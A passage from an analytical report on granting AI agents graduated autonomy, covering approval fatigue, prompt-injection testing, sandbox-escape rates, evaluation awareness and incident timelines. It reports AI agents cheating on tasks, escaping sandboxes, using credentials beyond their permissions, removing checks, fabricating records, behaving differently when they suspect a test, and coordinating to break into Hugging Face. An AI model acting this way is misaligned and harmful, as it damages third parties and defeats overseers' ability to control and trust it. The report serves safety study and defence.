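| 4 | Repeated tests of whether the agent still serves its purpose; a halt when confidence drops | Continuous identity checks, an override the agent can't tamper with | Automated detection and containment |

Most controls, including logging, isolation and identity checks, remain from one scope to the next, but some of the strongest do not. Strict read-only access no longer applies at Scope 2, and the prescribed path and the approval before each change no longer apply at Scope 3. At Scope 4 no person starts the task, so there may be no request to compare the agent's actions with.

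Monitoring has to make up for much of this. AWS warns against assuming that people have less to do at the higher scopes. They approve fewer actions, but they have more auditing to do and more complicated controls to build.

For Scope 4, AWS's framework recommends boundaries that adjust themselves. This is in some tension with AWS's advice to NIST that the deciding limits should be deterministic and outside the agent's influence. An organisation could follow both by letting software adjust a limit, such as how many calendars the agent may search in an hour, up to a ceiling that only people can raise.

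### The stages in the SANS and AWS guide

The guide from the SANS Institute and AWS also describes four stages, but bases them on the system's complexity. They range from basic chat agents to what AWS calls multi-agent ecosystems, in which agents delegate subtasks to one another and negotiate access. AWS says each stage includes every security requirement of the stages before it.

The two scales can rank the same system differently. The calendar agent at Scope 1 already uses a tool to search calendars, while the guide's simplest stage comes before an agent has any tools or autonomy. (Help Net Security reports that prompt injection is already a danger at that stage.) A large team of agents would count as advanced in the guide, but it would only be at Scope 2 if a person approved every change it made. An organisation that uses both scales should probably apply the stricter result.

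The guide also has a rule for individual actions. High-impact actions go to a person however confident the system is, and low-impact actions with high confidence run unattended. Ignoring confidence for high-impact actions is sensible because an agent misled by an attacker may be very confident.

### How many clean cases justify a step

AWS recommends starting at Scope 1 or 2 and extending autonomy based on evidence. Each time the agent proposes an action, the organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what actually happened. If these agree for long enough, the organisation can replace approval beforehand with review afterwards, and may eventually give the agent full autonomy for that type of operation. AWS recommends doing this one operation or workflow at a time. Some limits would stay for the foreseeable future, however good the record, because certain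 actions have unacceptable consequences.

AWS doesn't say how long is long enough, but simple statistics give a rough answer. Suppose the invoice agent has made 300 payments without an error. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct payments in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. For any record with no failures, dividing three by the number of cases approximates this upper limit.

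The same calculation gives very different answers for different types of action. A hypothetical record after a few months might look like this:

| Type of action | Cases, all clean | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an approved invoice | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Answer a vendor's question | 300 | 1% |
| Change a vendor's bank account | 20 | 14% |

Whether these rates are good enough depends on how much harm a failure would cause. A 1% failure rate may be fine for routine replies to vendors, but if the agent made 100 payments a day, it would mean one wrong payment a day. Bank account changes are the most dangerous of the three and the rarest, so the agent may never handle enough of them to justify letting it make them alone.

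The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and that conditions stay the same. Three hundred invoices from one vendor, all in the same format, are much weaker evidence than 300 from different vendors. A new model or tool changes the conditions, so the count should restart, or the old cases should at least count for less. If no attacker sent the agent anything during those months, its clean record is no evidence of how it handles an attack.

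OpenAI therefore requires more than a good record before a team increases an agent's reach. Under its "expansion gate", the team must document the credible ways the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval.

### Withdrawing autonomy after a failure

Most proposals make autonomy easier to lose than to gain. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. Promotion requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, but the system demotes the agent automatically when quality falls. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, sets evidence requirements for each level of autonomy and also demotes agents automatically, for instance if a model upgrade makes their results worse.

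The statistics support this asymmetry. If a company can tolerate a failure rate of 0.1%, an agent at that rate has less than a 10% chance of failing in its first 100 cases, so even one failure is a fairly strong warning. After one failure, the company needs about 470 cases in total, instead of 300, to rule out a rate above 1%.

A demoted agent can keep running. AWS suggests requiring more approvals or removing some of the agent's actions while people investigate. Huang would restore the old level only after the team has found the root cause and tested the agent thoroughly at the lower level, and the head of security has approved.

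Automatic demotion, however, can leave an organisation short of reviewers. If the invoice agent has been paying 100 invoices a day on its own, demoting it sends all 100 to a clerk who may not have reviewed one for months. The organisation has to keep enough trained reviewers to handle those invoices, or accept that payments will stop.

### What approvers miss

Graduated autonomy relies on human approval to protect the organisation in the early stages and to supply much of the record that later justifies removing that approval. Approval serves both purposes less well if people approve requests without reading them.

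AWS acknowledges that reviewers may start to approve by reflex if every action needs approval, and describes this as shifting liability to people whom the system has set up to fail. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that reflexive approval is common, though they measure different things.

Approval rates are the most common measure of inattention. In its first account of Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model to check actions in place of a person, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. Its figure in August 2026 was 97%. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so these figures are not error rates. A better sign of inattention is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People evidently do object when they see a whole course of action, but rarely when they see a single command.

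Approval rates also leave out users who have turned off approval requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

Users give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic called this a "steady accumulation of trust", but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Experienced users also interrupt the agent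 more often, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), so some may have switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers measured missed dangers directly. The testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Auto mode did far better, missing 116 of the 1,053 commands. The results give little support for having people review actions as well, because the testers mostly noticed dangers that auto mode also noticed. They caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. If their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16.

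There is also some evidence from real work. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may be doing different work. In its first account, Anthropic also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

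*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request might show the command to run a setup script but not what the script would do to the user's files. These figures can't show how often approval fails, since nobody files a report when it works, but they do show that inattention isn't the only cause, because even a careful user can't judge a request that doesn't state its effect.

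### Making approvals count as evidence

Poor reviewing also makes the record that an organisation uses to extend autonomy less reliable. Suppose a company counts every approved case as clean, and its reviewers catch only 13.6% of bad proposals, as Anthropic's testers did. Then 300 approvals in a row rule out only failure rates above about 7%, because at that rate the reviewers would still refuse only about 1% of proposals. This is a good reason to follow AWS in recording outcomes as well as decisions.

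Organisations can also improve the reviews. OpenAI suggests showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, instead of just a familiar tool's name. The clerk would then see "change the bank account for vendor 118, which is due $40,000 this month" instead of "update vendor record". *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for requests whose consequences are hard to reverse. A company could also copy Anthropic's experiment and occasionally insert fake bad proposals to measure how reliably its reviewers catch them.

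When reviewers refuse an agent's command, they should be able to say whether they object to the method or the goal, because the agent can't tell which from the refusal alone. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended boundary.

The Digital Apprentice starts each skill with a period in which the agent only observes. During this period, a company could have the clerk process invoices as usual without seeing what the agent would have done, then compare the clerk's decisions with the agent's. This would give cleaner evidence than asking the clerk to review the agent's proposals, which the clerk might approve without checking. It takes as much labour as having no agent, so it suits a few weeks before launch better than permanent use.

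Suppliers can also raise an agent's autonomy without any of this evidence from the customer. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as automated scripts. In AWS's terms, the default moved from Scope 2 to roughly Scope 3. Anthropic had published evidence for the change and lets administrators lock the mode, but if a company hadn't locked it, a software update may have given its agents more autonomy.

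### Should agents do sensitive work yet?

Supporters of graduated autonomy disagree about how much autonomy agents should have now. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, give the most cautious advice. In joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate, they recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and consider whether a simpler solution would do or whether a repetitive task needs doing at all.

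AWS and OpenAI describe a path to much wider authority for agents. For financial transactions and changes to valuable live data, AWS starts with an agent that recommends and a person who decides. OpenAI's guide uses invoice payment as an ordinary example. Read literally, the Five Eyes advice would rule out the invoice agent for now, because it has access to the company's finances and moves its money.

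The gap is narrower than it first appears, because the limit to low-risk work seems to be a starting point. The same Five Eyes guidance recommends graduated autonomy. For high-stakes actions, it specifies both human approval and agreement among several agents, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised starting with lower-risk uses and expanding autonomy as assurance matures.

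There is still disagreement about whether approval makes sensitive work safe enough to begin now. The agencies think security practices, evaluation methods and standards are too immature, and tell organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The evidence on approval supports their caution, since a person who refuses one dangerous command in seven is a weak safeguard. AWS and OpenAI sell agent products, so they benefit from wider use, while the agencies don't lose out when work that agents could have done is left undone.

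But a cautious organisation that keeps agents away from sensitive tasks never collects the evidence it would need to change its mind, because a clean record at sorting newsletters is almost no evidence of how an agent will handle paying invoices. Even an observation period requires the agent to read the invoices. The best compromise is probably to allow sensitive work where an external limit caps the loss, such as payments under $500 to accounts already in the vendor register. The organisation then doesn't have to rely on the approver, and it still collects evidence about payments.

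### What a single scale hides

Huang mainly criticizes AWS's framework for raising agency and autonomy together across its four scopes. The fraud monitor has the read-only access of Scope 1 and starts its own work as in Scope 4, so it fits neither. Huang also objects to calling read-only agents "no agency", because they choose what to search for and how to combine what they find, and can reveal confidential information in the process.

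Huang proposes a grid instead. One axis is the agent's access (read, write or both), and the other is its autonomy (low, medium or high). Each position is numbered from one to three, and the risk score is the product of the two numbers. The fraud monitor, which is read-only and highly autonomous, scores three. An agent that can only write, and needs approval for every change, scores two. Yet Huang argues in the same article that the fraud monitor is inherently the less risky of the two. The grid improves on a single scale, but combining the two numbers into one score produces a single scale again and loses the same information.

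Reversibility is missing from both. The calendar agent that books meetings and the invoice agent that pays bills on request are both at Scope 3, but a meeting is easy to cancel, and a payment to a criminal's account may be impossible to recover. *Separating Capability from Permission* does include reversibility at its third level, where each action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some other means of limiting the damage.

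An agent's level of access has to count separately from the reversibility of its actions, because reversibility alone can mislead. Reading a file changes nothing, but OpenAI points out that the disclosure of sensitive data can't always be undone.

These problems mostly disappear if an organisation sets autonomy for each type of action instead of for the whole agent. The Five Eyes guidance recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Huang describes an agent that changes server settings freely in test environments but needs approval in live ones. Claude Code's auto mode works similarly. Edits inside a project skip its check because developers can review them in version control, but auto mode never approves sending secrets outside, even at the user's request.

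For the invoice agent, the settings might be:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Reasonable setting |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply to a vendor | Yes, until someone sends it | No approval |
| Pay an approved invoice to a registered account | Sometimes | Approval at first, then later review below a spending cap |
| Change a vendor's bank account | Yes, but perhaps not the payments made in the meantime | Approval every time |
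| Read the whole ledger | Not always, if the contents leak | No access unless the task requires it, and then no outside email |

Dividing the work this finely makes the evidence slower to collect. If the agent's 300 clean cases are spread evenly over ten types of action, each type has only 30, too few to rule out a failure rate of 9%. Grouping actions by consequence helps. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) organises permissions around a few everyday consequences, such as spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information. An organisation could pool cases within each group, as long as it excludes rare and dangerous ones, such as changes of bank account.

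## Can an agent be shown to be safe before release?

An agent builds up a record slowly in live use, and its mistakes there have real consequences. A test can run thousands of cases in a day without risking anyone's money. The more that tests can establish about an agent's safety before release, the less an organisation has to rely on external limits and monitoring, and the stronger the case for building protection into the application.

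### Twelve defences and attackers who adapted

The best-known warning about tests of prompt injection is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025). It reports attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its developer's rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

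Results for two of the defences varied widely with the method of testing. Both defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, in one case by repeating the request after the outside text. In AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks, success rates for the attacks were as low as 1%. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other.

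A fixed set contains attacks that worked on earlier models, so a developer can adjust a defence until it stops all of them without making it any better at stopping new ones. Fixed sets are still useful for catching regressions, such as a new version of the invoice agent obeying a malicious email that the old version ignored. But passing the set is weak evidence that the agent will resist a new email written to get past it.

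Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and tested each defence alone. Someone attacking the invoice agent might get only a few tries before triggering an alert, and would also have to get past the payment system's rules. Unlike CaMeL, none of the 12 defences sets the agent's plan before the agent reads outside text. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on a model to resist or recognise malicious text, but not against application controls in general.

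### Prompt injection rates in 2026

Newer models resist injection much better, even when attackers adapt. In June 2026, Anthropic published the system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts per scenario.

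What such a figure means depends on what it counts. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeeded, and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 200 tries has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9959^200). An attacker who made 500 attempts could expect about two successes, compared with five against the 99% filter that Willison considers a failing grade. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far safer. Buyers should ask suppliers which one they mean.

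Outside tests also show low rates. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. On coding and computer-use safety tests, however, it scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next system card, notes that resistance to injected text improved further.

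In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, but the true success rate for attacks like those in the benchmark could still be as high as about 0.3%. The result doesn't establish a limit for other kinds of attack. Fable 5 did worse in those tests than against the adaptive attacks in its system card, presumably because the tasks and the agents' set-up were different. Rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare.

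A company can use these figures to choose between two models given the same test, but not to predict how many malicious invoices will succeed, because that depends on how many attackers try and how hard. If one successful attack could empty an account, there is good reason for a spending cap even when the success rate is very low.

### Rule-breaking without an attacker

Tests for unprompted misbehaviour have also produced much better results recently. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping from it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

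| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The drop is far too large to be chance, and it supports the view that developers can train a known fault out of a model before release. The rate in ordinary work could be lower or higher than 3.1%. Most real tasks have a legitimate solution and a stronger sandbox, which should make escapes rarer. But real tasks can also last longer and involve more systems, which gives an agent more opportunities to break a rule.

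The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. Each model cheated without being prompted to, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% across 475 runs per model. These rates are lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

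AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and attributes much of the difference between models to how developers trained them. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable replacement will follow rules better or worse without testing it. It also can't rely on asking the agent, because the models described their own cheating as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

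Developers can also search for misbehaviour adaptively, as Nasr and colleagues did for successful injections. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change a model's tasks and surroundings, observe what it does and use the result to choose what to try next. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns such findings into fixed tests for later models.

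### Models that suspect a test

These results are useful only if a model behaves in tests roughly as it would in real use. This is harder to assume now that models increasingly recognise tests. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

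A model might suspect a test and behave no differently, so Anthropic also looked in the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found these signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

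*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) points out that researchers have known for some time that a model's awareness of being tested can affect results. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, training reduced covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, from 13.0% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model. But covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' reasoning, and fell when they added such thoughts. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* notes that some of the improvement may therefore apply only in tests.

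A study OpenAI published in November 2026 found the opposite effect when it compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, presumably because they took the warning for an attacker's text. The study matched test cases to real ones only approximately, but it shows that evaluators can't correct for models' awareness of being tested by simply assuming that models behave worse in real use.

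Safety tests can provide much less evidence when a model often suspects it is being tested. As an illustration, using figures from two different tests, suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of 1,800 scenarios. Only the other 72 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 72, its true failure rate in such cases could be as high as about 4%. The real uncertainty is larger, because those 72 scenarios may differ from the rest in ways that also affect the model's behaviour.

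More realistic tests would help, but Anthropic is concerned that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). Models also sometimes mistake real work for a test. In OpenAI's study, they voiced that suspicion in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. This mistake can be dangerous. In AISI's July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 targeted real people, and in later replications it often reasoned that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right, though OpenAI's results suggest that such evidence is better for revealing a fault than for measuring how often it will occur.

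### What Rice's theorem rules out

Tests only sample an agent's behaviour, so a mathematical proof that it is safe would be better. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* that no checker can decide for every agent whether it is safe. They rely on Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

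Their proof for agents goes roughly as follows:

1. Call an agent safe if it never attempts a forbidden action, whatever input it receives. Suppose someone has a perfect checker that can tell whether any agent is safe.
2. Take any computer program and build an agent around it. The agent ignores all outside instructions, runs the program, and deletes the company's files if the program ever finishes.
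3. If the checker calls this agent unsafe, the program must finish at some point. If it calls the agent safe, the program must run forever.
4. The checker can therefore tell whether any program will finish. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it in every case. So the perfect checker can't exist.

Shi and colleagues extend the argument to checkers that also consider the agent's current situation. A harmless-looking step may lead to a harmful one later, so judging the first step would require predicting every step that follows.

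The theorem is correct, but it only rules out a checker that works for every agent, not a proof about one particular agent. Shi and colleagues themselves note that an agent that does nothing is always safe. The theorem also applies to ordinary software, yet AWS has proved that its policy engine refuses requests by default. A practical checker can also reject any agent it can't verify, though it will also reject some safe ones.

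Real agents also have limits that the theorem's idealised programs lack. If the harness stops an agent after 500 steps, the agent always finishes, so the halting problem doesn't arise. Checking every possible input would still take far too long, because even a short email can be worded in an astronomical number of ways. In practice, the obstacle to proving a language model safe is the size and complexity of the model and its inputs, rather than undecidability.

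External limits avoid the problem. If the file system refuses every deletion by the agent in step 2, the files are safe whether or not the program finishes, and nobody has to predict what the agent will attempt. A company can prove, without knowing anything about the model, that its payment system rejects any payment above $10,000. CaMeL's restricted design also makes its guarantee about fixed plans possible.

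Such proofs cover only properties that someone has stated precisely, such as "no payment above $10,000". A rule like "no payment the clerk would have objected to" is not easy to state that way. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read email, which it could use to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. They propose letting an action proceed only if trust in the agent's information and intentions outweighs the action's risk. But someone would have to measure that trust reliably, which raises the same difficulties as testing.

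### Changes that void earlier tests

Most test results stop applying when the model changes, even if its name stays the same. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports on two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in simulated cyberattacks. The earlier version completed an attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, and the later one in six of ten. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance, but the later version also completed a second simulation that the earlier one never completed.

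The version that outsiders test may also differ from the one customers get. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the independent evaluator METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. A new version can also be worse than its predecessor in some respects. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusals after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had declined.

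A single product may use more than one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Help Net Security. A company that builds an agent on Fable should therefore include such requests in its tests, especially since the injection rate for Opus 4.8 was about five times that of Fable 5 in the coding test.

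Longer tasks can expose faults that short tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Researchers told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it got past its sandbox and published them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on posting to GitHub, so the sandbox had appeared adequate. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long tasks. It paused access to the new model, trained it to remember instructions better and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

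For the invoice agent, these changes would call for different tests:

| Change | What to test again | What should still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | All behaviour, with and without attacks | Caps inside the payment system |
| Reworded prompt or new harness | Ordinary tasks, injections and requests for approval | The same caps |
| New or updated tool | Every chain that includes the tool, and every rule that refers to its inputs | Limits at systems the tool can't reach |
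| New source of outside text | Injections through that source | Fixed lists of permitted payees |
| Longer tasks or more memory | Memory of instructions, and the sandbox | Expiry times on credentials |
| Wider permissions | The worst outcome the agent could cause | Access checks for other agents |
| New attacks, with no change to the agent | Resistance to attackers who adapt | Proofs that don't depend on the model |

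Companies may overlook new attacks because no software release prompts a retest, so they need to schedule tests against them by date. A change to the agent's components can trigger a retest automatically if the component inventory is up to date, and the agent can run with less autonomy until it passes.

### Tests that predict incidents

The disagreement over testing would be much smaller if test results before release reliably predicted behaviour afterwards. OpenAI has begun working on this by having a new model continue real conversations, with identifying details removed, and using its rate of misbehaviour to predict the rate after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared these predictions with the actual rates for types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The predictions were more accurate than assuming the previous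 model's rate in 8 of 11 comparisons, and more accurate than predictions from a set of challenging prompts in all 4 comparisons.

These results are promising, but the sample is small. Chance alone would produce at least 8 wins in 11 comparisons about one time in nine. The simulated conversations also aroused suspicion about as often as real use did, a considerable improvement on traditional tests. But agents are harder to simulate because a second model has to generate their tools' responses, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation.

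A test that gives the wrong rate can still help a buyer choose between models. In OpenAI's study of warnings, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. OpenAI also reports that improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production, though it gives no figures.

A more decisive study would have developers publish a predicted rate for each type of failure before release, and have outsiders count the failures in real use over several releases. If the predictions were accurate for serious failures as well as common ones, organisations could rely much more on testing and application controls. Organisations would still need external limits and monitoring for serious failures if the predictions were accurate only for common, minor ones. The second result seems more likely for now, because serious failures are so rare.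 To show that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, testers would need about 300,000 realistic test actions with no such harm.

Counting failures in real use is also difficult. OpenAI points out that monitors miss some misbehaviour, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, no one can see what the model would have done next. A low incident count could therefore mean that the tests were right or that the monitoring was poor. To tell which, investigators could check a random sample of sessions by hand, including sessions that raised no alarm.

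A company can run a small version of this study on its own agent. Before release, it could use its tests to predict how many of the next 1,000 invoices the invoice agent will handle wrongly, and record the prediction. After a clerk has checked all 1,000, the company can compare the prediction with the actual number of errors to judge how far to trust the same tests when the supplier next changes the model.

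## Can operators detect and stop harm in time?

Some failures will get past every test, so an organisation has to catch them while the agent runs. Monitoring helps only if people or software act on its findings before the damage is done. Four incidents give the best evidence of how long that takes:

- OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.
- Agents in a test by the UK's AISI targeted strangers on the internet.
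- Another OpenAI agent read non-public files on an Australian government site.
- A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database.

Operators usually measure containment time from the alert, so when one reports containing an incident within an hour, the agent may have been acting for days before the alert.

### The warnings OpenAI had before July

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could download software from an internal package server, and many of them shared a credential for it.

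OpenAI reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. Agents that got stuck began leaving one another messages on the package server and looking for ways to cheat. They found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which they guessed might hold material about the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

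OpenAI's own timeline, in UTC, contains several earlier chances to stop this:

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Passed messages through the package server and reached the internet | An internal team noticed, but the tests continued |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network, which raised an alert | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run needn't stop |
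| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package server until it failed | Responders found that agents had administrator control, took the server offline and revoked credentials |
| 6–7 July | | OpenAI started a rebuilt server with tighter restrictions and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Used the package server's accounts in unusual ways, which raised an alert | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
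| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in |

The 27 June entry is the most troubling because the monitoring worked and responders still let the run continue. They already knew which test was causing the activity and that agents were using the package server to pass messages and move around the network. An agent whose task is to break into software will set off alarms even when it behaves as intended, which may be why this alert didn't seem urgent.

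A week later, OpenAI discovered the takeover of the package server only because the server stopped working. By then, agents had held administrator control of it for more than a week. Responders had a rebuilt server running within hours and had closed the routes they knew about, but incident response leaders still didn't understand the importance of the message board. Within two days of the rebuilt server coming online, agents used previously unknown flaws to get back on the internet.

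On 19 July, responders also took five and a half hours after the alert to halt the first run. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent completed its assigned test task.

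OpenAI took between half a day and ten days after the alert to contain the incident, depending on how containment is defined. Responders spent the first hours of 20 July removing 22 administrator accounts and disabling 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but it found one more version running and shut that down on 29 July.

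### Fifty-eight hours inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face had much less warning, because its first sign of trouble was the attack itself. The times below come from OpenAI's report and from Hugging Face's technical timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). They are measured from the first leak of internal data, at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July.

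| Time since the first leak | What the agents had achieved |
|---|---|
| 26 minutes | Shared working Hugging Face credentials with other agents |
| 11.5 hours | Run their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| 15 hours | Taken full control of one machine |
| 18 hours | Gained administrator rights over several groups of machines |
| 44 hours | Copied private source code |
| 58 hours | Made their last recorded move, after staff cut off network access |

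The last figure fits Hugging Face's own estimate of roughly two and a half days, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The jump at 18 hours came from an ordinary mistake in which someone had given a shared account full administrator rights. Narrower permissions would have slowed the agents at the most damaging point of the attack.

Hugging Face has given two somewhat different accounts of how it noticed the break-in. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company credits software that uses a language model to sort security signals, and says that correlating these signals exposed the break-in. According to noze, Hugging Face acknowledges in its later timeline that several tools produced signals during the attack, but that nobody connected them or raised their severity as they should have. Both accounts can be true if the signals were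 connected late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

Investigators also had to work out the damage, which meant going through more than 17,000 recorded actions. The commercial AI models they tried first refused to help because the logs were full of attack commands. Hugging Face then used an openly available model on its own machines and did in hours what it would have expected to take days. According to noze, a simple search of the logs would have found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, so a quick review could have left many of them usable.

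According to the Hugging Face summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents reached only five customer datasets, apparently connected with the tests. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace its credentials, but it couldn't undo the copying.

### AISI's hour, and the three days before it

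AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to test models' hacking skills. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

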